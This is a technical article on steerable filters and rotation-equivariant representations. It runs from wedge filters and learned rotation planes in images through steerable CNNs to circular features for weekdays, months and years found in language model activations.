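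A later version of the study, by Püspöki, Fageot and colleagues under the same title, adds a proof that the estimator is unbiased. It also states that if the greatest common divisor of the harmonics present is k, one can find the angle only up to multiples of 360/k degrees. Harmonics 3, 6 and 9 therefore leave three possible angles, while harmonics 1 and 3 leave one.

In practice, the pixel grid limits how many harmonics a small filter can represent. The tests also supplied the pattern's identity and exact centre, which a program usually has to estimate first.

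### Lines that end

A program that doesn't know whether it is looking at a line or an edge can't rely on either member of a quadrature pair alone. Freeman steers both members to an angle θ and adds their squared responses. This sum, the oriented energy, has a Fourier series that contains only even frequencies:

E(θ) = C₁ + C₂ cos 2θ + C₃ sin 2θ + higher terms.

The pair (C₂, C₃) works like a new set of coordinates. Half its angle approximates the dominant orientation, and its length measures that orientation's strength. The result is exact if only one orientation is present at that point.

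E(θ) contains only even frequencies, so it repeats every 180 degrees. This is correct for a line that passes through the centre of the filter, but not for one that ends there. Simoncelli and Farid (1995), in *Steerable Wedge Filters*, traced the problem to the symmetry of derivative filters. Even-order derivatives contain only even harmonics, which a half-turn leaves unchanged, and odd-order derivatives contain only odd harmonics, whose sign a half-turn reverses. Squaring removes the sign change, so both give the same result after a half-turn.

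With a fourth-derivative filter pair, which takes eleven basis filters, the oriented energy at the end of a vertical line had two equal peaks, one along the line and one pointing into empty space. For a corner with arms at 90 and 180 degrees, the peaks were near 135 and 315 degrees, where there was no line. Higher-order derivatives have narrower peaks but the same symmetry, so they don't fix these errors.

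Simoncelli and Farid's wedge filters contain odd and even harmonics together. Take the simplest pair with equal weights, cos φ + cos 2φ and sin φ + sin 2φ. If a line runs from the centre towards angle α, the oriented energy is

[cos(θ − α) + cos 2(θ − α)]² + [sin(θ − α) + sin 2(θ − α)]² = 2 + 2 cos(θ − α).

The energy reaches 4 along the line and falls to 0 on the opposite side. Multiplying harmonic 1 by harmonic 2 produces a term at their difference frequency, 1, which breaks the symmetry. With harmonics 1 and 3, the difference frequency would be 2, and the energy would repeat every half-turn.

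In *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis* (1996), Simoncelli and Farid use the first N harmonics and weight them to concentrate the energy as tightly as possible around the correct angle. Each added harmonic requires two more basis filters. With five harmonics and ten filters, the end of a line gave a single peak, but the arms of a cross or a corner blurred together. Nine harmonics and 18 filters separated the arms and gave three peaks for both a T-junction and a Y-junction. The derivative filters had given four peaks for the T-junction and two for the Y-junction.

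The wedge filters don't split into a pass along the rows and a pass down the columns, so they need more computation for their size, although seven-by-seven filters were large enough in these tests. They also work best when centred on the junction. As the centre moved away in steps of two pixels, the peaks drifted from the true directions of the lines.

### Lines that cross

Where two lines cross, the vector (C₂, C₃) can be short even though the contrast is high. If the energies of the lines added, equally strong lines at 0 and 90 degrees would give the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel. Freeman found no dominant orientation at the crossings in a test picture. Equally strong lines at 0 and 60 degrees would give (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866), whose sum has length 1 and points at 60 degrees. Halving that angle gives an orientation of 30 degrees, which neither line has.

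The higher terms of E(θ) can show both orientations, but only if the energies do add, and in general they don't. Filter responses add, while their squares contain an extra product. Suppose that at some filter angle, one line alone would give the quadrature pair a vector of length a with phase p, and the other would give length b with phase q. Together they give an energy of

a² + b² + 2ab cos(p − q).

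For a = b = 1, the total can be anything from 0 to 4, although the separate energies add up to 2. The third term varies from pixel to pixel because the phases do. In Freeman's picture of a horizontal line crossing a vertical one, the oriented energy peaked at the correct orientations at some pixels, peaked at wrong orientations at others, and had no preferred orientation at still others.

Averaging over neighbouring positions removes this interference, because cos(p − q) alternates between positive and negative as the position changes, while a² + b² varies more slowly. Averaging many photographs of the same scene would not remove it, because it is not random. Freeman therefore blurs the energy across the picture before looking for peaks. The blurred energy of the cross was almost the same as the sum of the blurred energies of the two lines. For a second-derivative pair, the energy contains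 only the angular frequencies 0, ±2 and ±4, so it's enough to blur it at five orientations and interpolate the rest.

Filters with narrower orientation tuning are an alternative, since a filter that responds to only one of the lines has no product term. But they need a larger basis and cover a larger area. Freeman estimates that the blur can be about half as wide as the narrowly tuned filters would have to be, so broadly tuned filters followed by blurring may locate the crossing more precisely. Both methods have to cover a larger area as the angle between the lines gets smaller.

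### A criterion for value against noise

Suppose we have many coordinate vectors, each measured at a known value of a parameter. Their direction tracks the parameter only if the spread of directions at a fixed value is small compared with the change in direction between values.

Dividing each vector in a group by its length and averaging the results gives a vector whose angle is the group's mean direction and whose length, R, measures the spread. Averaging the angles as plain numbers would put the mean of 359 and 1 degrees at 180 degrees instead of 0. When the spread is small, the standard deviation of the angles is about √(2(1 − R)) radians, so R = 0.995 corresponds to 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees.

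With this spread, a single measurement can easily distinguish directions 30 degrees apart but not 2 degrees apart. The average of 100 independent measurements has an error of 0.57 degrees, so the group means might still show a regular 2-degree step. In that case the direction depends on the parameter, but the parameter can't be read from one vector at that resolution. If the means coincide within their errors, there is no evidence that the direction depends on the parameter.

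If the spread in angle comes from noise of constant strength in the coordinates, it should also shrink as the vector gets longer. Doubling the length halves the spread, from 5.7 degrees at length 5 to 2.9 degrees at length 10. A spread that stays the same at every length must have another source, such as a second property of the input that turns the vector, or differences in the parameter within a group.

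Both kinds of spread can occur together. If they are independent, the squared spread is

τ² + s²/A²,

where τ is the part that doesn't shrink. Suppose the spread is 6.5 degrees at length 5 and 4.1 degrees at length 10. Solving the two equations gives s of about 0.5 and τ of about 3 degrees. Even a very long vector would then still vary by 3 degrees around its group's mean direction.

This calculation requires s to be the same at all lengths. If the noise grows in proportion to the signal, the spread stays constant even though it is entirely noise, and identifying it as noise requires repeated measurements of the same input. It's also better to sort the vectors by a known cause of their length, such as contrast, than by the measured length, which is itself noisy.

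Discrete labels can also meet the criterion. Seven labels at evenly spaced angles, with a little noise around each, have a small spread, large differences between the means, and less spread when the vector is longer. The criterion therefore distinguishes a value from noise, but distinguishing a continuous value from discrete labels requires inputs that fall between the labels.

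## Learning the subspace from examples or building it into a network

Every subspace so far came from a formula for the transformation. Nobody has a formula for the smooth changes in a film of animals moving through grass, but one can try to learn the subspace from pairs of pictures taken before and after a change. If the transformation is known and everything else has to be learned, one can instead build the subspace into a network and train the remaining weights. Both approaches preserve the direction within the subspace, which a network trained only to ignore a transformation may discard.

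### Planes from pairs of pictures

Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, made two assumptions. The transformations form a compact commutative group, and they preserve the length of the vector of pixels. Rotations satisfy both, and so do cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. The space of pictures then splits into irreducible blocks, mostly planes, and each transformation turns the vector in each plane by some angle. For a picture x and its transformed copy y, the model is

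y = W R(φ) Wᵀx + noise.

The columns of W are orthonormal filters grouped in pairs, with each pair spanning a plane. Multiplying x by Wᵀ gives its coordinates in each plane, R(φ) rotates the jth pair of coordinates by the angle φⱼ, and W converts the result back into an image. Cohen and Welling call the method toroidal subgroup analysis because a list of independent angles specifies a point on a torus.

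Training can find W without knowing the angles because a rotation preserves the energy in each plane. Suppose a picture has the coordinates (1, 0) in a first-harmonic plane and (1, 0) in a third-harmonic plane. Turning it by 30 degrees changes these to (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1), and each plane still has an energy of 1. A wrong W might pair the first coordinates of the two planes. That pair goes from (1, 1) to (0.87, 0), so its energy falls from 2 to 0.75. A rotation within a plane cannot change the plane's energy, so the model would have to treat the loss as noise. Training adjusts W to make the observed pairs as probable as possible, averaged over all angles, which favours planes that keep their energy.

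### A distribution over each angle

Let u be the coordinates of x in one plane, v the coordinates of y, and θ the angle from u to v. If every angle is equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the angle φ, given the pair, is proportional to

exp[κ cos(φ − θ)], where κ = |u||v|/σ²

and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. This is a von Mises distribution, the counterpart of the bell curve on a circle, and κ measures how concentrated it is.

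For u = (3, 4), v = (−4, 3) and σ = 0.5, θ is 90 degrees and κ is 100. The standard deviation is about 1/√κ = 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, which agrees with the rule s/A from the previous section. If both vectors have length 0.5, κ is 1, and the best angle is only 7.4 times as probable as the opposite one. *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations* (2010) had already learned transformations from image patches and video, but it gave a single estimate of the parameter, found by iterative search. Computing the posterior takes one pass through the filters, and the result shows when an angle is unreliable.

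Prior knowledge about the angle is represented by an arrow that points in the expected direction, with a length equal to the confidence in it. A measurement adds an arrow of length κ in the direction θ, and the sum gives the updated distribution. For example, adding a measurement of (0, 10) to a prior of (10, 0) gives (10, 10), which is an estimate of 45 degrees with a concentration of 14.1.

Comparing a picture with itself gives θ = 0 and κ equal to the energy divided by σ². The energies therefore measure how precisely each plane determines an angle, and they don't change when the picture transforms. They also give the smallest distance between transformed copies of x and y. If each plane can turn freely, the best rotation lines up u with v, and the squared distance is the sum of (|u| − |v|)² over the planes.

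### One parameter for all planes

When the picture rotates, one number, s, sets the rotation angles of all the planes, so they can't turn independently. Cohen and Welling therefore also describe a coupled model, in which plane j turns by ωⱼs, where ωⱼ is a whole number called the harmonic of that plane. If two planes had ωⱼ values such as 1 and 2π instead, their pair of angles would never return to its starting point and would eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible pair, so the coupling would impose almost no constraint.

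The log-probability of s is, up to a constant, the sum of κⱼ cos(ωⱼs − θⱼ) over the planes. For the two readings combined in the previous section, with κ = 25 for the first harmonic and κ = 1 for the third, the sum has its highest peak at the same weighted average, about 41.3 degrees. The program can find this peak without first choosing among the third harmonic's three candidates. For a picture with threefold symmetry, three equal peaks remain, which is correct because three different rotations explain the pair equally well.

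The coupled model also distinguishes pictures that a model with independent angles would confuse. The profiles 0.75 cos φ + 0.25 cos 3φ and 0.75 cos φ − 0.25 cos 3φ have the same energy in each plane, but the first is sharply peaked and the second is broad with a dip in the middle, and no rotation turns one into the other. They differ in the third plane's angle minus three times the first plane's angle, which is 0 degrees for the first profile and 180 degrees for the second. Rotation doesn't change this quantity, but Cohen and Welling warn that it is unstable when either plane has little energy.

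### Tests with rotated noise and digits

Cohen and Welling trained the version with free angles on 250,000 pairs of 16-by-16 patches. The first patch in each pair was random noise, and the second was the same patch rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Noise is suitable because rotation by a given angle applies the same linear map to every picture. After each update, the program made the 100 filters orthogonal again.

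The learned filters were clean waves in angle, as the theory of steerable filters predicts. To find each plane's harmonic, Cohen and Welling rotated patches by 0.1 degrees and divided the angle through which the plane rotated by 0.1 degrees. The results ranged from −11 to 12, where a negative sign means that the plane rotates the opposite way. A few planes got a value of 0 even though their filters had a higher frequency. The planes were learned from pairs of patches with unknown rotation angles, but finding their harmonics required known rotations.

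The second test used handwritten digits, each turned by a random angle, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifier gave each test digit the label of the nearest training digit, so the methods differed only in how they measured distance. Distances based on the energies did much better than pixel distances. They also did better than tangent distance, an older method that approximates small transformations by straight lines. The exact distance under a single shared rotation was about as accurate as pixel distance on upright digits. This shows that the planes separate rotation from shape well enough for rotation to be discarded, but it doesn't measure how accurate the angles are.

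### Averages over many pairs

In *Unsupervised learning of a steerable basis for invariant image representations* (2007), Bethge, Gerwinn and Macke learned a complete image basis that is steerable under rotation. They used an antisymmetric version of canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds related directions in two sets of data. They showed that the antisymmetric version finds planes from an average called the bivector. In *Biological Learning of Irreducible Representations of Commuting Transformations* (2022), Genkin, Lipshutz and colleagues worked out what this average contains.

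For one pair of pictures, x and y, the bivector is the matrix yxᵀ − xyᵀ. In a plane where x is (1, 0) and y is (cos θ, sin θ), its only independent entry is sin θ, the area of the parallelogram that x and y span. Whitening the pictures gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between directions. If the pictures are whitened and the transformation doesn't depend on the picture, the average bivector has one block for each plane, and the block's strength is twice the average of sin θ. A singular value decomposition separates planes whose strengths differ.

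If every pair differs by a rotation of 20 degrees, the first harmonic has a strength of 2 sin 20° = 0.68 and the second 2 sin 40° = 1.29. The fourth and fifth both have a strength of 1.97, because the sines of 80 and 100 degrees are equal, so the decomposition can return a plane that mixes the two harmonics. The ninth harmonic turns by 180 degrees and has a strength of zero, so this method can't find it. If rotations in both directions are equally common, every plane has a strength of zero and the method can't find any of them.

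Genkin and colleagues' second method finds the directions in which the differences y − x vary most. The strength of a plane is now 2 minus twice the average of cos θ, so opposite rotations no longer cancel. Neither method would work on Cohen and Welling's training pairs, because the sine and cosine of every harmonic average to zero over a full turn. The first method would give every plane a strength of 0, and the second would give every plane a strength of 2. Cohen and Welling's method can use these pairs because it fits each pair separately.

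Genkin and colleagues tested both methods on a million generated pairs in a ten-dimensional space with three known planes of rotation, and both recovered the planes and their angles. They also trained the bivector method on rotated patches of natural photographs, then trained a small network to predict the second patch from the first patch and the learned angles. The network also rotated handwritten digits, which it had never seen, much as an ordinary image rotation does. This is stronger evidence than the appearance of the filters, because the angles had to carry enough information to rotate a new picture.

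For films with many kinds of motion, Bethge and colleagues clustered the bivectors and learned planes from the clusters. The resulting filters were generalised quadrature pairs, in which the angle is a phase. A basis learned from rotated pictures can be compared with filters derived from theory, but no formula gives the correct planes for these films.

*Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) made that comparison with another method, which looks for planes whose energy changes as slowly as possible from frame to frame. For cyclic shifts, the method recovered sine and cosine waves almost exactly, and the energies stopped changing. For rotated square patches, the last few planes had no clear structure, because rotation brings unpredictable new material into the corners. Cutting the patches into discs removed the problem, and all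 the filters became waves in angle.

Shifting a window over a larger photograph brings in new material, so the energies still changed. For shifts of up to one pixel, the energies of new pictures changed less with the learned planes than with exact waves, by an average of 0.154 against 0.177. A learning method can adapt to a transformation that is only approximately a group, but the planes it learns then depend on the pictures and the size of the shifts as well as on the transformation.

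### Phase in natural films

The training material of Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (2008), was footage of animals in grassland beside rivers and streams. Their model builds each 20-by-20 patch as a sum of terms

a(t) × [cos φ(t) × (first filter) + sin φ(t) × (second filter)].

This is the formula that shifts a wave's phase, except that training determines both filters. The model has 400 pairs for 400 pixels, so it has twice as many filters as dimensions. The planes the pairs span therefore overlap, and a program has to search for the amplitudes a and phases φ that rebuild the patch. The search favours solutions with few active pairs and slowly changing amplitudes, but does not constrain the phases.

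After training, most filters were small oriented wave patterns, and the two filters in each pair were roughly in quadrature. The phase tracked an edge's position within the patch, and the phase's rate of change tracked the edge's motion. The filters are probably small because of the preference for few active pairs, since Lies and colleagues found that a preference for slow change alone discourages localised filters.

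A second layer learned which phases tend to change together. Shifting stripes changes their phase in proportion to how fine they are. Some of the 100 learned components had this pattern and moved the whole patch. Others moved only part of it, stretched it horizontally or warped it. Cadieu and Olshausen couldn't explain some components and suspected that others came from motion too fast for the film's frame rate.

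In pictures generated by the model, changing one amplitude made an edge appear or fade, and changing the corresponding phase moved the edge. Turning on one second-layer component produced similar motion in four patches with different contents. These tests show how the phase affects generated pictures, but finding out how accurately it measures a known displacement in a film would take a comparison like the one with the 0.1-degree rotations.

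### Building the group into a network

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, took the opposite approach and fixed the transformation rule before training. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same learned filters at every position. Let Φ(f) be the features that such a network computes from a picture f. The feature space is steerable if, for every transformation g in the group,

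Φ(g f) = π(g) Φ(f),

where π(g) is a linear map that depends on g but not on the picture. To find the features of the rotated picture, one needs only the features of the original and the angle. The responses of steerable basis filters have this property for rotation about the filters' centre, and the definition extends it to features many layers deep.

At a single position, the condition restricts the weights. If ρ(h) is the chosen map on the output channels for a rotation or reflection h, and Ψ is the matrix of filter weights, then

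ρ(h) Ψ = Ψ h

must hold for every h. As an example, consider two 3-by-3 filters, with 18 weights in all, whose pair of responses should turn by 90 degrees when the picture turns clockwise by 90 degrees:

1. A half-turn must reverse both responses. Opposite weights in each filter are therefore negatives of each other, and the centre weight is zero. This leaves four free weights in the first filter.
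2. A quarter-turn must take a response of (1, 0) to (0, 1). The second filter is therefore the first one turned clockwise by 90 degrees, and it has no free weights of its own.
3. If swapping left and right should reverse the first response and leave the second unchanged, the first filter must have the rows (−a, 0, a), (−b, 0, b) and (−a, 0, a).

Training sets only a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives the pair of edge filters from the beginning of this article. With a = 1 and b = 2, the vertical edge from that example gives a vector of length 160, and the diagonal edge gives one of length 170. The constraint guarantees equal lengths only for the rotations and reflections in the group, which here are quarter-turns and mirror images.

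The step after the filters must also be compatible with the group. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero. This leaves the vector (3, 4) unchanged, but rotating it by 90 degrees first gives (−4, 3), which becomes (0, 3) and loses two-fifths of its length. Cohen and Welling allow functions that change only the vector's length. Another option is to store the positive and negative parts of each coordinate separately. The two vectors become (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3, 0), which contain the same numbers in a different order, so a fixed linear map still takes one to the other.

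They tested the design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 2,000 training pictures, an ordinary network had an error of about 30%, and most steerable networks with a single type of feature had between 30% and 40%. A mixture of types reduced it to 24.48%. With all 50,000 training pictures, the best steerable network reached 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a competing network with three times as many weights. These were leading results in 2016. The results suggest that the constraint helps most when data is scarce, and that a poor choice of feature types can cancel the benefit.

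### The same constraint since 2025

Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, derive the constraint from pattern matching. An ordinary convolutional network compares one filter with the picture at every position. If it also compares the filter at every rotation, the output at each position is a function of angle, and the harmonics of that function are the steerable features. For a filter K(y) that turns features of one type into features of another, they state the condition as

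K(Ry) = ρ_out(R) K(y) ρ_in(R)†,

where R is a rotation, y a point of the filter, and † the conjugate transpose, which for these matrices is the inverse.

In two dimensions, a feature of type n is a complex number that a rotation by θ multiplies by e^(inθ). The condition then requires a filter from type m to type n to have the form a(r) e^(i(n−m)φ), which is a single angular harmonic with a free radial profile a(r). A filter from brightness, which has type 0, to a feature of type 1 is therefore a(r)(cos φ + i sin φ). If a(r) is r times a Gaussian, the real and imaginary parts of this filter are Freeman and Adelson's pair of first derivatives. The network only has to learn a(r) during training, because the rotation group fixes the dependence on angle.

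Newer work keeps this condition but solves it differently or applies it in new settings. Garbarz (2026), in *Bases of Steerable Kernels for Equivariant CNNs*, chooses a filter value at one point that satisfies a simpler condition, then uses the equation to compute the values at the other points. In two dimensions, this would mean choosing a(r) along a single ray and obtaining the rest by rotation. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (2026) treats the condition as a hard constraint on the weights in three dimensions. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) extends the theory to bounded regions, where a shift can move part of the image outside the region, and recovers the usual condition as a special case.

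### Fixing one part and learning the other

Some methods impose the group on only part of the system. In *Steerable 3D Spherical Neurons*, Melnyk, Felsberg and Wadenbäck (2021) train a classifier with unconstrained weights on three-dimensional point clouds in a standard orientation. Each unit in the first layer measures how far a point lies inside or outside a learned sphere. Rotating the sphere about the origin changes this measurement only through the dot product of the point and the sphere's centre, so a constant and three first-order terms describe every rotated copy. After training, they replace each unit with four rotated copies, whose spheres' centres form a regular tetrahedron, and interpolate between them.

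*MIRROR* (2026) sets the rotating planes in advance and uses recorded robot interactions to train a network that maps observations to 64 coordinates. Of these, 32 form 16 planes that all turn by the same angle, and the other 32 don't change. A 30-degree turn in these planes is exact by construction, but the corresponding change in the observation need not be a 30-degree rotation, because training determines what the angle represents.

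*Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) learns even the transformation matrices. The method requires only the knowledge that the same unknown action applies to several samples, and it learns a space in which that action is linear. Its theory covers finite groups, so the learned action alone does not determine values between the group's steps.

### When to trust the coordinates

If the transformation is known, building it into the network is safer than learning it from examples, because the coordinates then move correctly even for pictures unlike the training data. On a pixel grid, this guarantee is exact only for transformations that map the grid to itself, such as quarter-turns. At other angles, the program must interpolate between pixels, and Kundu and Kondor derive a bound on the resulting error. The constraint fixes how far the vector turns when an object turns, but not which direction represents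 upright.

Learning is the only option when nobody can write down the transformation, but the planes it finds may not correspond to a single transformation. Genkin and colleagues assume that all pairs come from one commutative group. Hocke and Martinetz point out in *Learning Transformation Invariance from Global to Local* that toroidal subgroup analysis and slow subspace learning each achieve invariance to only one transformation. If a film contains both rotations and shifts, no small set of planes is invariant under both, so a method that must return planes will return a compromise. Even with rotation alone, two planes of the same harmonic but different radial profiles always turn together. Any fixed mixture of them fits equally well, so the exact shape of the filters isn't meaningful, though the angle is.

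One can check a learned plane by applying known amounts of the transformation to new pictures. The energy should stay constant and the angle should grow in proportion to the amount. The check needs large amounts as well as small ones, because a plane that mixes harmonics can appear correct when the amounts are small. For example, a plane might mix the fourth and fifth harmonics equally. If a picture has equal amplitude and phase in both, rotating it by 0.1 degrees changes the energy by less than one part in a million and turns the angle by 0.45 degrees, as if the plane had a harmonic of 4.5. A quarter-turn halves the energy, and a half-turn reduces it to zero.

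## Finding candidate subspaces in trained networks

To check a plane learned from pictures, one can rotate new pictures by known amounts and see how their coordinates in the plane change. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which planes to check, and no operation on text gradually turns Tuesday into Wednesday. Researchers therefore search the activations for subspaces where the points form a pattern that a set of separate one-dimensional features would not produce.

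### A statistical definition

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some inputs and is inactive on the others. A two-dimensional feature is separable if rotating and shifting its plane can make the new coordinates, a and b, independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Any Gaussian cloud is separable, because its coordinates are independent when they run along its axes. The feature is a mixture if rotating and shifting the plane can make b constant on some share of the inputs, while b takes other values on the rest. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible, and only irreducible features count as truly multidimensional.

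Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b, meaning the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit into a narrow band

|v·f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v·f + c),

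where one may choose any direction v and offset c, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For the weekdays in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the values were 0.95 bits and 0.475, both better than for typical groups of features.

We can't tell from these scores whether the directions between the days mean anything. Suppose the days are seven exact, equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon. A band can pass through two of them, so under the strict definition they form a mixture. But their mixture index is only 2/7, or 0.29, close to the roughly 0.22 for points spread evenly around the circle. Engels and colleagues note that the scores don't require continuity.

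### Searching through a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them, with positive weights. Engels and colleagues argue that its dictionary will contain many vectors for an irreducible plane. Two vectors span a plane, but both would have to be active for most points, and the training penalises the number of active vectors. It costs less to learn many vectors that point in different directions around the plane and to use each one for the points near it. Neighbouring vectors then have a high cosine similarity, which suggests a search:

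1. Link every pair of dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set as a group.
2. Rebuild the activations from the vectors of one group, ignoring activations for which none of these vectors is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt points, which are the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Then inspect the planes by eye or compute the two scores.

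This search covered 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. When Engels and colleagues ranked the groups by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, the weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Another way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th. The scores can therefore produce a shortlist, but someone still has to look at the plots. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they had found so few interpretable groups.

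One possible reason is that cosine similarity is a poor guide to which vectors belong together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1-8B. Rebuilding a known curve took many more vectors than its subspace had dimensions, and individual vectors often covered only part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues then took three vectors each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and tried to recover the three groups using five similarity measures. Cosine similarity failed to recover them. This isn't surprising for a circle, since three vectors spaced evenly around it have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another, so no positive threshold would link them.

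Measures based on when the vectors are active did better. One was the probability that one vector is active given that another is, and another came from an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of vectors depends on each other after accounting for all the others. Vectors that cover different stretches of a curve are rarely active together, so the model gives them a strong negative coupling. The comparison involved only nine vectors, but the same model also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

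### Intensity, angle and apparent noise

In Olah's account, from Anthropic's July 2024 update, the length of a feature's vector gives its intensity and only the direction carries meaning. Features must combine by addition, which works if each feature's subspace is almost perpendicular to the others. The weekday points in GPT-2 roughly fit this account. Their first principal component tracks intensity, and the circle in the second and third components gets wider as intensity grows, so the points lie on a cone.

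Each ray from the origin behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A researcher who tests for Tuesday alone will find a direction for Tuesday, whether or not that direction is part of a circle. Olah therefore concludes that much of the evidence for one-dimensional features fits multidimensional ones equally well.

Length and direction separate this cleanly only where the group acts by rotations, as we saw with the moment filters. Olah's account is therefore plausible for a cycle such as the week, but a much stronger assumption for an open-ended scale.

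Olah warns that apparent noise may help to keep neighbouring points apart, and higher harmonics can have this effect. On a plain circle, the vectors for January and February are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Adding a second harmonic with half the amplitude of the first lowers this to 0.79, and adding a third harmonic with a third of the first's amplitude lowers it to 0.73. A plot of the circle alone doesn't show these extra components, and a researcher who finds them elsewhere may mistake them for noise. But they depend on the month in a regular way, just as the weak third harmonic of a steerable filter depends on the filter's angle.

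### Why text produces circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these circles to simple statistics of text. They start with word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same short window of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The matrix

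Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Training such a model nearly amounts to finding the eigenvectors of M and multiplying each by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

Suppose now that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words along some continuum. For the months, this means that April and June have the same value as October and December. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix of months is then the previous row shifted by one place, which makes it a circulant matrix. Michaelis and Sommer had used the fact that waves are the eigenvectors of such a matrix, and the proof takes one line. Write C(d) for the entry at a signed separation d, and multiply the matrix by the wave e^(ikx). The result at month xⱼ is

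Σ C(d) e^(ik(xⱼ + d)) = e^(ikxⱼ) × Σ C(d) e^(ikd),

where both sums run over all separations d. The last sum is the same for every month, so the matrix has only multiplied the wave by a number. That number is the same for k and −k, because C doesn't depend on the sign of the separation, so the two waves combine into a sine and cosine pair. If θ is the time of year as an angle, the coordinates of a month are therefore proportional to aₙ cos nθ and aₙ sin nθ for each harmonic n.

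The amplitudes depend on how quickly the association between months fades with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that it fades roughly exponentially, as e^(−d/σ), where the unit of distance is half a year. With many evenly spaced words, this gives

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

For σ = 1, the first three harmonics have amplitudes aₙ of 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The plane of the first harmonic holds 59% of the variance and the plane of the second holds 16%, which is why the two largest components show a circle. With equal noise in all coordinates, each weaker harmonic still adds about as much precision to the angle as the first, because n²aₙ² is almost the same for every n.

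The months in Wikipedia come close to the assumed symmetry, and word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia have the predicted shape. In three dimensions, the circle of months bends into a saddle because the third component belongs to the second harmonic. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the components again followed the predicted waves. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, also had the predicted circle of months.

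The exception was "May", whose vector in the word embeddings lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they computed the components. In the language model, the word appeared in the sentence "The month of the year is May", which makes its meaning clear, and the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the components, but usually not their absolute size, partly because the real matrix M also has negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

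### Removing the pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months. They describe the test as removing those sentences, but they edited the matrix instead, setting every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months around a circle in the right order.

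The proposed explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". These words determine each month's position without any direct comparison between months. The circle could still be recovered from only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order.

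The recovery requires the embedding to have far fewer dimensions than there are words (25,000 here). Training then keeps only the largest patterns in the matrix, and the season is a large pattern because so many words share it. Changing 144 entries hardly affects that pattern. An embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros.

This result makes a circle weaker evidence that a model computes with it. A word-embedding model has the circle but does no calendar arithmetic, and Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 even though it fails at such arithmetic. The symmetry also applies only to words that exist. For the weekdays, it predicts seven points with the right spacing but nothing about the directions between them.

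### Scales with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. It still has the same value along each diagonal, but its rows are cut off at the ends instead of continuing on the other side. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential decay. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer come in pairs or complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The table compares the two cases for σ = 1, where the range is two units long.

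| Component | Cycles over a closed range | Relative amplitude | Cycles over an open range | Relative amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 2.02 | 0.35 |

A sine without its matching cosine doesn't span an invariant plane, so moving forward ten years doesn't rotate the coordinates. The length in the plane of the first two components also varies, from 0.60 units at the middle of the range to 0.90 at the two ends, according to the formulas. A researcher who read length as intensity would conclude that the years at the ends are more strongly present.

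The word embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses those wars so much. In Gemma 2 2B, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations because the model reads numbers digit by digit.

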